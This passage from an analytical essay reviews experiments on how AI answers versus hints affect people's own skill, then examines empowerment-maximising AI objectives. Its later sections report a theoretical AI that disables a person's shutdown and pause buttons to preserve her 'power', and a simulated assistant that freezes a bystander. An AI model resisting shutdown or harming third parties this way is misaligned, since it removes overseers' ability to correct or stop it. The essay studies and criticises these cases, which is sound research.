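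Villages without any programme would matter as much as the others. If they trained their own mechanics within a few years, the course would only have brought forward something that was going to happen anyway. The researchers would also have to follow the villages for a long time. A team that visited Uganda only once, four years after the grants, would have reported a 38% gain in earnings without knowing that it would later disappear.

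## What AI answers and AI hints do to people's own skill

A water agency would need years to learn whether villages with trained mechanics do better than villages that received only repairs. Researchers can study AI help more quickly, because they can give hundreds of people the same AI and then switch it off. They randomly assign some people to practise a task with the AI and others to practise alone, then test everyone without it. Comparing the two groups' scores on that test shows whether the help improved or weakened people's own skill. Scores during practice are poor evidence of skill, since the AI may have produced the answers.

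This design measures capacity more directly than the experiments with rival schools, which ended once pupils had chosen help or reacted to it. A chatbot also has no school or nationality whose status it could defend. But researchers usually randomise only who gets an AI and let participants decide what to ask it for, so they have better evidence about help in general than about how answers compare with hints.

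### Fractions with and without a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5, a language model made by OpenAI, in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solution to each problem, so a participant could just type "answer?" and copy the reply. The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

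Pay did not depend on the score, and anyone could skip a problem without penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The second experiment repeated the first with a short pretest added, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table shows how people did on the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after practice with AI | Solved, after practice alone | Difference (standard deviations) | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, after practice alone |
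|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| 2: Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| 3: Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with an AI could pass that test without knowing any fractions. This removed 26% of those who practised alone and only 3% of those with the AI, which left more skilled people in the comparison group. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on the pretest instead, and lost about 12% of each group. The difference in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

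A drop of six percentage points on three problems means about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. That is a small loss, though it came after only about 15 minutes' work. The reading result is larger but comes from only 168 people.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get instant answers start to find ordinary effort slow and never find out what they could have done alone, but they measured neither effect. Another possible explanation is that the people who practised alone had solved more fractions.

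### Who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, participants with the AI reported how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who took full solutions did worse afterwards, while people who took hints did about as well as those who had no AI. At first sight, this is what we would expect from Nadler's distinction.

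But the participants sorted themselves into these groups. Those who ignored the AI (third row) had the same practice as people who never had one, yet they solved 89% of the final problems instead of 77%. By a rough test, the probability of such a difference by chance is about .03. The people who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more interested from the start, although the groups scored similarly on the pretest, which had only three easy problems. If good students tend to ignore the AI, weak ones probably tend to ask for answers. Some of the gap between answer-seekers and everyone else may therefore have existed before the experiment.

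In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, such as a timer that keeps counting while other code runs. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could write both programs correctly. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The researchers watched screen recordings instead of relying on what participants said they had done.

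The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = .010). That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. Anthropic, the AI company that employs Tamkin and supported Shen through a fellowship programme, reports averages of 50% with the assistant and 67% without. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the harm. The programmers with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, and the difference was not statistically significant.

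The scores differed most on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had made more errors and fixed them themselves, which is probably how they learned to find errors. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so experience did not obviously protect people from this effect when they were learning a new tool.

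Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 people with the assistant into six patterns of use.

| What they did | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had the AI write the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
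| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

These groups are tiny and self-selected, so the scores are at most suggestive. But they don't divide simply by whether people got full solutions or tools. The two people with the highest average took complete programs from the AI and then asked how they worked, while those with the lowest average asked for help one piece at a time. Whether people did any of the thinking themselves seems to have mattered more than what the AI gave them. A full solution makes it easy to skip that thinking, but people can still do it.

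The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, almost the same as programmers who had no AI. Even those who used AI thoughtfully do not seem to have learned more than they would have alone.

Cheating is another problem in these experiments. In two early pilots, Shen and Tamkin found that 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so they moved to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use AI on the final problems. Some may have used it anyway, but it is hard to say which group would have been more tempted.

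### An ordinary chatbot and a tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment comparing AI answers with AI hints among nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session, they solved practice problems and then took an exam without any resources. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others with GPT Tutor. A control group had only textbooks and notes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, teachers helped to design GPT Tutor, which gave pupils hints instead of direct answers.

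An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot, improved practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor improved them by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had access to AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed this harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

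This is the best evidence that the kind of AI help matters, because the pupils did not choose which chatbot they got. It does not completely isolate the effect of hints, since GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input. The researchers claim only that the tutor largely avoided the loss, not that it taught pupils more than a textbook did. A pupil who more than doubled her practice score with GPT Tutor may have been no better at maths afterwards than a classmate who worked alone.

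Other experiments have found gains from AI help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who got maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains, but the difference was not significant. AI help will look better when the control group gets no help than in an experiment like Liu and colleagues', where the control group saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake.

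Full answers can also teach if the explanation is good enough. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 people choose exercises for others, in most cases with an AI's recommendation. Ordinary explanations listed every reason for the AI's choice. Contrastive ones were based on a prediction of what the person would probably have chosen, and explained only why the AI's choice was better, for example that swimming is easier on sore knees than running.

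People who read the contrastive explanations became better at choosing on their own than people who read the ordinary ones, and their decisions during practice were just as accurate. Both groups received full solutions, but only the contrastive explanations addressed a mistake the reader was likely to make. The researchers tested only short-term learning, so the improvement may not last.

### Thinking before asking

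In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) measured how long people tried to solve a problem before asking for help. Their analysis covers 124 American graduates who used logical clues to put six objects in order. Participants first worked alone, then spent 20 minutes with help available to some of them, then worked alone again. The "AI" was simulated and always right. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and deducted a fraction of a point. Because this help gave part of the answer without any explanation, it was neither a full solution nor much of a tool.

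Wu and colleagues counted how many objects people placed correctly per minute. From the first stage to the last, this rate rose by 1.95 for people who had no help available, 1.66 for those whose requests were expensive and 1.32 for those whose requests were cheap. The order fits the idea that easy help slows learning, but the evidence is weak. The comparison between cheap help and no help used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and the usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about .20. The difference in speed is clearer. In the last stage, people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none, though they were about as accurate.

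Wu and colleagues then estimated each person's *latent ability*, a hidden quantity that they inferred from accuracy and speed together. Someone who orders the objects correctly in one minute is probably better at the puzzles than someone who needs two, but either could be lucky once. The model allows for such luck. It treats a person's final ability as their starting ability plus a change, and estimates what the change depends on:

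expected change = 0.668 − 0.531 × starting ability + 0.125 × solo share

*Solo share* is the proportion of time on a puzzle that someone spent working before first asking for help. Both solo share and starting ability are measured relative to the average participant. The formula means that most people improved, and that those who started lower or worked alone for longer improved more. Each additional minute spent working alone, out of the 20 available, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests, it had almost no connection with improvement (0.0004).

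This suggests that two people can ask for help equally often and learn different amounts, depending on how hard they try first. But nobody randomised how long people waited, and those who enjoy puzzles may wait longer and learn faster. The plausible range for the solo share figure, from 0.002 to 0.246, only just excludes zero. Of the 124 people, 75 never asked for help, including the 42 who couldn't, so only the other 49 could show whether waiting longer matters among people who ask.

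### How much to help, and when to stop

Learners get stuck with too little help and miss out on practice with too much. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who studied computer tutors for mathematics, called this the *assistance dilemma* in 2007. The right amount of help varies, partly because some difficulties teach people something and others only waste their time. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, programmers without AI lost time on details of Python that had nothing to do with Trio, and only 60% finished both tasks. The researchers then added hints about those details and left participants to deal with Trio themselves.

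The right amount of help also depends on the learner. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports two five-week experiments with 387 high-school physics students. In the first, AI hints improved the results of low achievers by 0.67 standard deviations, while ordinary workbook answers lowered the results of middle achievers by 0.54. High achievers did not improve significantly and became worse at managing their own learning. In the second, when students could ask the AI for help whenever they liked, high achievers improved by 0.38 standard deviations, while lower achievers became less independent learners.

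These results fit together reasonably well, because strong students may know better than weak ones when they need help. But the researchers looked at several outcomes in several ability groups, and the first experiment had only 121 students. With so many comparisons, some will probably look significant by chance.

Teachers often deal with the dilemma by giving plenty of support at first and withdrawing it as the learner improves. Educators call the support *scaffolding* and its withdrawal *fading*. An engineer might repair the poorer town's pump while a trainee watches, guide the trainee through the next repair, and then only answer questions by phone. The trials by Liu, Shen and Bastani and their colleagues instead gave people as much help as they wanted and then suddenly none, so they can't show how much skill people would keep if the help faded.

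To withdraw help at the right time, a tutor has to know what the learner can do alone, and this is hard to tell while the learner is getting help. When Wu and colleagues predicted each person's final performance from how they had done in the middle stage, the predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for people who hadn't. So a tutor that planned to withdraw its help would need to regularly set problems for the learner to solve alone.

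Anthropic says that learning modes in commercial products, such as Study Mode in ChatGPT and Learning mode in its own Claude Code, are designed to foster understanding, but its study tested only an ordinary assistant. GPT Tutor is a reasonable guide to what such modes might achieve. So is the trial in four high-school classes described in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, 2025). Pupils who did their homework with GPT-4 learned at least as much as those with traditional homework, and one group learned significantly more.

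In both trials, though, researchers decided which pupils would use the tutor. A learning mode that people have to switch on will mainly attract those who already want to learn, and 61% of the people with an AI in Liu and colleagues' second experiment mainly wanted answers. Liu and colleagues think a more Socratic AI is worth testing, but they doubt it would solve the problem as long as people can easily get answers elsewhere. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, however, reports that an AI can support students' control over their own learning if its rules forbid it to supply answers.

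### Help that nobody asked for

Many AI products now offer assumptive help, which is help given before anyone asks for it. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 American employees to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking for help, and others imagined being offered help they hadn't requested. The helper was either a colleague or ChatGPT. Participants then rated how much the help threatened their sense of competence.

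| Helper | Requested | Not requested |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help from either helper, but the difference was three times as large for the colleague as for ChatGPT. Whether people had asked for the help explained about 7% of the variation in threat when the helper was human and less than 1% when it was ChatGPT. AI help was more threatening than human help only when people had asked for it, since unrequested help from the two was about equally threatening. The abstract states that AI help was more threatening without mentioning this condition.

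Harari and Amir think requested help from a colleague feels safer because people can return the favour, which they can't do for an AI. This resembles Nadler's idea that people accept help more easily when they can repay it. But the scenario allows other explanations, such as that some employees may worry the software will replace them, which would make even requested help uncomfortable.

In a second experiment, 571 employees imagined an AI add-on for their presentation software. Threat averaged 2.47 when the add-on responded to a request, 2.93 when it offered help and waited for permission, and 2.84 when it produced a draft presentation without asking. The unrequested draft was the fullest solution, but it was no more threatening than the offer. If anything, people minded the interruption rather than the completeness of the help.

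Participants were reacting to imagined situations, and their average ratings were low. The threat was to people's competence as individuals, so it was not social identity threat. Even so, participants who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or use the tool again. This reluctance could protect people's skills if it led them to do the work themselves, but the experiments did not test this.

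### Longer periods, other skills and groups

Most of these experiments lasted under two hours, and Liu and colleagues tested people only minutes after removing the AI. They acknowledge that the effect could fade within days or build up over years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted practice tended to improve more slowly, but this was not true of those the researchers could match to the rosters of two elite programming competitions. The researchers think that competitions which forbid AI select people who use it to add to their practice rather than to replace it.

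That is plausible, but the study only observed users, and people who are losing interest in programming may both improve slowly and let an AI do their exercises. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole field. Experiments have repeatedly found that people do no better, or do worse, on their own after AI help, but this does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. It is much easier to observe people using skills they already have than to tell whether they are acquiring new ones.

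Some of these skills may not be worth keeping. Few adults need to do fractions by hand, and those who always have a calculator lose little by forgetting how. Liu and colleagues reply that children need fractions before they can learn algebra, and Shen and Tamkin reply that people have to understand code to check what an AI writes. Both replies are reasonable, but they justify keeping particular skills, not every skill that AI might weaken. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because an AI can easily correct syntax errors.

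As with the pump repairs, a lot depends on whether people have an alternative. A programmer who can choose among several assistants, and could relearn Trio in a week, risks little by relying on one. Someone who can no longer tell whether the code works has also lost the ability to judge the help they are getting.

These experiments also measured individuals rather than comparing a higher-status group with a lower-status one, so they don't test the intergroup helping model. But AI could change the gap between such groups even if both had the same AI. In Dai and colleagues' second experiment, strong students gained from help on demand while weaker ones became less independent, and the Codeforces study found a similar split between elite competitors and other users. If pupils at a prestigious school use a chatbot to check their reasoning and pupils at a struggling school use it to finish their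 homework, the prestigious school's lead would grow without anyone trying to defend it. Researchers could test this by giving both schools an ordinary chatbot one year and a tutor that only gives hints the next, and comparing how the pupils do without AI at the end of each year.

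## Whether a superintelligence could give help that builds capacity

Pupils at a struggling school can still hope to catch up with the prestigious one, but people would probably have no hope of catching up with a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody can yet run experiments on help from one. The intergroup helping model covers both the helper's motives and the recipient's position, and one part could apply to a superintelligence even if the other doesn't.

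### A helper with no rank to defend

Nadler explains higher-status groups' preference for giving full solutions by their wish to stay ahead, which an AI may not share. Status in his sense also depends on something both sides value, and an AI may not value being cleverer than people. Its help could still create dependence, whatever its motives. If an AI fixes the poorer town's pump within a minute every time it fails, the residents may never learn to fix it themselves.

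Commercial pressure could also push an AI toward full solutions. Companies train assistants partly on whether users like the replies. A resident whose pump works again is pleased today, and nobody asks her five years later whether she could run the water system. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-life AI assistant use, warns that training for short-term satisfaction may unintentionally undermine users' long-term empowerment. The study claims to provide the first large-scale evidence that conversations with current assistants could disempower people, although evidence of potential harm is weaker than evidence of actual harm.

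The owners of an AI may have motives to keep others dependent, even if the AI has none. A company that charges for every repair loses money when its customers learn to do their own. A government could let other countries ask its AI for answers but refuse to share the system, so that they never catch up. Nadler's model would then apply to the relationship between two groups of people, with the AI as the means of helping.

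### Whether people see a capable machine as a rival

People already work with machines that outperform them at some tasks, so the recipients' side is easier to study. *Head and Heart* (Grundke, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Würzburg, reports two experiments on whether such machines make people feel their status is threatened. In the first, 104 students joined a video call with a small robot called NAO and worked on 40 word puzzles alongside it. Whichever contributed more, the student or the robot, would get priority in a raffle for 25 euros. Grundke gave the students fake feedback, telling some that they had supplied 80% of the solutions and others that the robot had. The second experiment repeated this online with 589 German adults and an AI that had no body.

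The table shows average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Who had supposedly contributed more | Status threat | Willingness to interact with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Robot | Robot | 3.64 | 4.51 |
| 1: Robot | Human | 2.56 | 4.37 |
| 2: AI without a body | AI | 2.96 | 4.79 |
| 2: AI without a body | Human | 2.39 | 4.12 |

People felt more threatened when the machine had outperformed them, by 0.89 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.40 in the second. Willingness to interact with the robot hardly differed between the two groups of students in the first experiment, and adults in the second were clearly more willing to interact with an AI that had beaten them. Grundke had expected the threat to make people less willing. In both experiments, people who felt more threatened were slightly more willing to interact with the machine (correlations of .22 and .27).

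These results fit poorly with the intergroup helping model. People still rank above machines in most workplaces, so someone who fears that a robot will soon outrank them resembles a member of a higher-status group whose advantage is shrinking. Nadler expects such a group to become more reluctant to accept help.

Grundke's explanation is that useful machines are both threatening and attractive. Adults rated the AI much more useful when it had outperformed them (5.25 against 3.64), and these ratings correlated at .68 with willingness to interact. Usefulness accounts for about half of the correlation between threat and willingness, which falls from .27 to about .13 when usefulness is held constant.

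The experiments only partly test the model, because the machine didn't help in Nadler's sense. It solved its share of a common task, and nobody had to choose between its answers and its hints. Word puzzles also matter little to most people, and Nadler accepts that higher-status groups will take help with minor matters. Grundke measured threat with statements such as "Soon, this robot will have higher status at work than I will have", which someone could agree with without feeling threatened.

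These statements concern a worker's own standing. Grundke cites research in which people felt threatened by robots they saw as an outgroup, but she did not ask her own participants whether they saw machines as a rival group or themselves as representing humanity. Her results therefore show that a machine can make individuals worry about their rank, but not whether it can cause social identity threat.

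### Help that nobody resists

People might come to see a superintelligence's lead as permanent, because nobody expects to match it, and as fair, because it really does know more. In Nadler's model, a lower-status group with these beliefs readily accepts full solutions. Nadler and colleagues suggest that growing refusals may be an early sign of discontent, but people who accepted the AI's higher status would have no reason to refuse. They might accept all its help, so a lack of refusals would not show that the help was harmless.

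The help might also stop being insulting, since everyone would need the superintelligence's answers, just as everyone needs surgeons. People could lose the ability to run their water supply and never feel humiliated. Surveys of how people felt about the AI would miss this loss, so researchers would have to test what people could still do without the AI.

Others may think the gap is permanent but unjust, for instance because the AI learned from books and messages that millions of people wrote, while one company keeps the profits. Nadler's diagram does not cover this combination, just as it does not cover the corrupt deal over the engineering college. These people might use the AI every day and resent it, though they would probably resent its owners more. Nadler's model also does not include a helper that belongs to somebody else.

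### Four kinds of capacity

Whether a superintelligence could give autonomy-oriented help depends on which capacity it is supposed to build. At least four are worth separating.

| Capacity | What it would mean in the poorer town | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Task skill | Residents can repair the pump | Switch the AI off and wait for a breakdown |
| Ability to check and refuse the helper | Residents can spot a bad repair plan and turn it down | Slip a faulty plan in among the good ones |
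| Enhanced minds | Residents can learn or remember more than people can now | Test them with no connection to the AI |
| Working institutions | The council can set water prices, settle disputes and replace its engineers | Let the council handle a drought alone |

An AI could build any of these without the others. Residents might learn to repair pumps but have no say in where the water goes. A council might be good at choosing among plans that nobody in town could have drawn up.

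Checking a solution is often easier than producing one. Anyone can tell whether water comes out of a tap, and a short computer program can check a long mathematical proof if the AI writes the proof in the right format. But nobody can quickly check whether a new pension system will still work in forty years. And even if a council spots a bad plan, it can refuse the plan only if it has an alternative.

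Enhancement doesn't fit Nadler's two kinds of help well. Suppose a superintelligence develops a treatment that doubles people's memory. The patient does nothing, so the treatment is a full solution in form, but afterwards she can learn things she couldn't before. The treatment would be much worse if its effect wore off whenever the AI stopped supplying doses. A large enough change might also alter what she cares about, and then it would be less clear that the help had made *her* more capable.

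A group's capacity includes its institutions, as well as its members' abilities. A country could have thousands of brilliant, enhanced citizens and no court they trusted. An AI could help by training officials or drafting clearer laws, but if it also settled every dispute itself, people would get less practice settling disputes with each other.

The ability to check and refuse the AI's help probably matters most at first, because people who keep it can ask for lessons later instead of having to hope that the AI offers them.

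### Counting what people can bring about

Some computer scientists have tried to turn building capacity into a number that an AI can maximise. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*, roughly the number of different outcomes someone can bring about through their own actions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, where only one agent has a key. The agent with the key is more empowered even if it never leaves the room.

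More exactly, empowerment is the highest possible *mutual information* between someone's actions and what happens later. Mutual information measures how much knowing the actions helps to predict the result, and it is zero if the same thing happens whatever the person does. When each action reliably leads to its own outcome, the calculation is simple:

empowerment in bits = log₂(number of outcomes)

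One bit is a single choice between two options. Suppose a resident of the poorer town can decide whether the pump supplies houses or fields, and whether it runs by day or by night. She can reach 2 × 2 = 4 outcomes, which is 2 bits. If an AI then builds a tank, she can also choose whether to store the surplus, which gives her 8 outcomes, or 3 bits.

What happens when the AI is absent depends on how it helped.

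| How the AI helps | AI present | AI absent |
|---|---|---|
| It operates the tank whenever she asks | 8 outcomes, 3 bits | 4 outcomes, 2 bits |
| It operates everything for years, and she forgets how to set the timer | 8 outcomes, 3 bits | 2 outcomes, 1 bit |
| It teaches her to operate the tank | 8 outcomes, 3 bits | 8 outcomes, 3 bits |

All three kinds of help score the same while the AI is present, because asking the AI for something counts as one of her own actions. An AI that maximised this score would have no reason to prefer a lesson to a full solution. The three kinds of help differ only in the last column, which shows her capacity.

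Unreliable outcomes lower the score sharply. If a valve gives her the wrong one of two results 11% of the time, that choice is worth only half a bit. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the original measure isn't clearly about attaining goals. For each goal that a person might have, they estimate how likely she is to attain it, with a discount for delay. They then raise each of these figures to a power (they suggest squaring it), add them up and take the logarithm:

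power in bits = log₂(sum of squared chances of attaining each possible goal)

If she can attain 8 goals with certainty and without delay, this again gives 3 bits. For the unreliable valve, it gives about 0.66 bits.

Their version also accounts for human error. An AI that maximised the original measure would offer as many options as possible, while one that maximised theirs would stop before the list became confusing. Their formula gives about 6 options for a rather careless chooser and about 19 for a more careful one. If someone gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1%, the AI should ask her to confirm once before acting. This raises her chance of getting what she meant, discounted for delay, from about 0.89 to 0.96.

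### Why a reliable AI might never teach

Heitzig and Potham expect an AI with their goal to teach people useful skills, but they call this an intuition and don't prove it. The pump example shows why it may be wrong. Suppose lessons would take 10 of the next 100 weeks. The resident has only her old 2 bits during the lessons. Afterwards she has 3 bits whether or not the AI is there, so her average over the 100 weeks is 2.9. If the AI operates everything instead, she has 3 bits while it is present and, once she has forgotten the timer, 1 bit while it is absent.

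If the AI is absent for a share *f* of the time, her average without lessons is 3 − 2*f*. Lessons raise her average only when *f* is more than 5%, so an AI that correctly expected to be available 99% of the time would do everything itself. A more reliable AI has less reason to teach, and a superintelligence might be very reliable.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that reducing dependence would need an extra assumption. They suggest making the AI plan as if there were a small chance, at every moment, that it would start acting at random or even minimising human power. This could work, but the designers would have to decide how large the imaginary risk should be. In the pump example, the AI would give no lessons if the risk amounted to 4% of the time, but a full course if it amounted to 6%.

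Another approach is to score the AI only on what people could do if it vanished. The AI would then have a reason to teach, but no reason to repair a broken pump while people were still learning. A sensible goal would have to count both immediate help and what people could do without the AI, and no formula can settle how much weight each deserves.

### Assistants that researchers have trained this way

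Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant should increase a person's control over their environment instead of guessing what they want. They tested a simplified version in which people shared control of a simulated vehicle or device with the assistant. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed the idea further. They warn that maximising a person's options can conflict with what the person wants, especially if their goal limits their other choices. Becoming a nun or having a child closes off many options, so an AI that maximised options might discourage both.

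Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that completes code. They reasoned that programmers have little influence while they type predictable code, because almost anyone would type the same thing. So they trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where a real decision begins. To find that point, they used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was, and kept the longest one whose probability stayed above a threshold, which was about 80% in their simulations.

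They then compared the assistant with an ordinary one in a study with 18 programmers. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the ordinary one, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the ordinary assistant, and 14 of the 18 programmers said they would enjoy using the new one more. The reported p-value of .015 is one-sided; the two-sided value is about .03. The threshold in this study was only about 6%, so the assistant offered suggestions much more readily than in the simulations.

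This is an improvement in who makes the decisions. However, the programmers worked alone only before they used the assistants, so the study can't show whether they could do more on their own afterwards. An experienced programmer probably loses nothing by letting software finish an obvious line. A beginner may learn by writing those lines, like the programmers who learned to find errors by making their own. The training method doesn't distinguish between beginners and experienced programmers, because it depends on how predictable the code is, not on who is writing it.

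### Empowering one group at another's expense

All three assistants served one person at a time. Yang and colleagues studied how helping one person affects someone else in the same space. They placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with boxes and walls. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a series of goals, and the assistant helped only the user. They measured how much the bystander's actions could still influence what happened, compared with when the assistant acted at random.

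The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues count any loss as disempowerment. If they applied this definition literally, an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander would still disempower it in roughly half of the layouts, so most of these figures are less alarming than they look. This does not explain the 96% figure. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as a nuisance and froze it to keep the user's path clear. The assistant had no rank to defend and no hostility toward the bystander, which was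 not part of its goal.

A superintelligence that served only the richer town could harm the poorer one in the same way, for example by rerouting a river that only the poorer town used. Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the earlier assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals with it.

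Heitzig and Potham don't simply add people's power together, because they want their AI to protect whoever has least. They use this formula, in which ξ sets how strongly the AI dislikes inequality:

total power = −log₂(sum over people of 2^(−ξ × power))

With ξ set to 1, the total for two people with 2 bits each is 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the total falls to about 0.68, although the bits still add up to 4. With ξ set to 3, taking away one person's only bit lowers the total no matter how much the AI helps seven other people who have 1 bit each.

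This would stop an AI from enriching one town by ruining the other. It also means that the AI, or whoever sets ξ, decides how much one group should give up for another, which is normally a job for political institutions.

### Whether people could send the helper away

The ability to refuse help is supposed to protect people if the help goes wrong, but an AI whose goal is for people to be powerful might limit that ability. Heitzig and Potham analysed a simple case in which one person has buttons to pause or destroy the AI, and the AI controls whether the buttons work. In most versions of the case, the AI leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because destroying the AI would permanently remove the power that its help gives the person.

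The AI disables even the pause button if the person is too likely to press it, or if she would lose too much power without the AI. The second condition is more worrying, because it means that dependence reduces the right to refuse. A resident who can run the pump by herself loses little by pausing the AI, so the AI lets her. A resident who has forgotten how to set the timer loses more, so the AI is more likely to have disabled her button.

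Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases human power by their measure. A good doctor might also hide a delirious patient's car keys. But the patient's family can overrule the doctor, and nobody could overrule the AI. Designers could keep the buttons out of the AI's control altogether, so that people's right to refuse would not depend on the empowerment goal.

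### Cures first, lessons later

Autonomy-oriented help seems deeply wrong if people die while the recipients learn. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a day and a superintelligence knows the cure. If it coaches human researchers for two years until they find the cure themselves, about 730,000 people will die in the meantime.

The AI could hand over the cure today and explain it next week. The programmes for very poor households combine relief and training in the same way, but a superintelligence could do so more easily. The engineers had to choose between repairing and teaching because their time was short, whereas an AI that can hold millions of conversations at once could do both, limited only by the learners' time.

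A harder version of the objection is that there will always be another disease, and if every serious problem gets a full solution, people will have only trivial ones left to learn from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gives part of an answer in his 2008 essay *Living By Your Own Strength*. He notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors strung their own bows and wove their own baskets, while we rely on tools we don't understand and couldn't make. He accepts that civilisation currently needs this specialisation, but suggests that people with surplus power could begin to treat life as a way of gaining new strengths, instead of specialising to stay alive efficiently.

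On this view, help should change as need falls. People need cures while they are dying, but once they are safe they have time to learn slowly. The transition is the weak point, because people who have had everything done for them for thirty years may no longer want to be taught, or may no longer know whom to ask.

### Who decides that people should learn

An AI that knows the answer but gives an adult only a hint is treating her as a pupil. She may have asked for the answer because she wants to spend the afternoon with her children. The economic argument for trade supports her getting the answer from the AI and using her time for something else.

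David Ellerman, who worked at the World Bank, wrote about the same problem in foreign aid in *Helping People Help Themselves* (2005). He argues that a helper can't make people autonomous by controlling what they do, and he advises helpers to start from people's present situation and respect their autonomy. He warns against help that overrides people's own plans, as when a donor attaches conditions to its money, and against charity that weakens their ability to help themselves. An AI that insisted on plumbing lessons would make the first mistake, and one that answered every question without comment would make the second.

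A superintelligence could avoid both by offering the answer and the lesson together and being honest about what each would do for her. *Who's in Charge?* similarly suggests that current assistants could check in with users from time to time, as people do in their relationships. Most people would probably still take the answer, as most participants with an AI did in the fractions experiment. That is their decision to make if they know what they are giving up.

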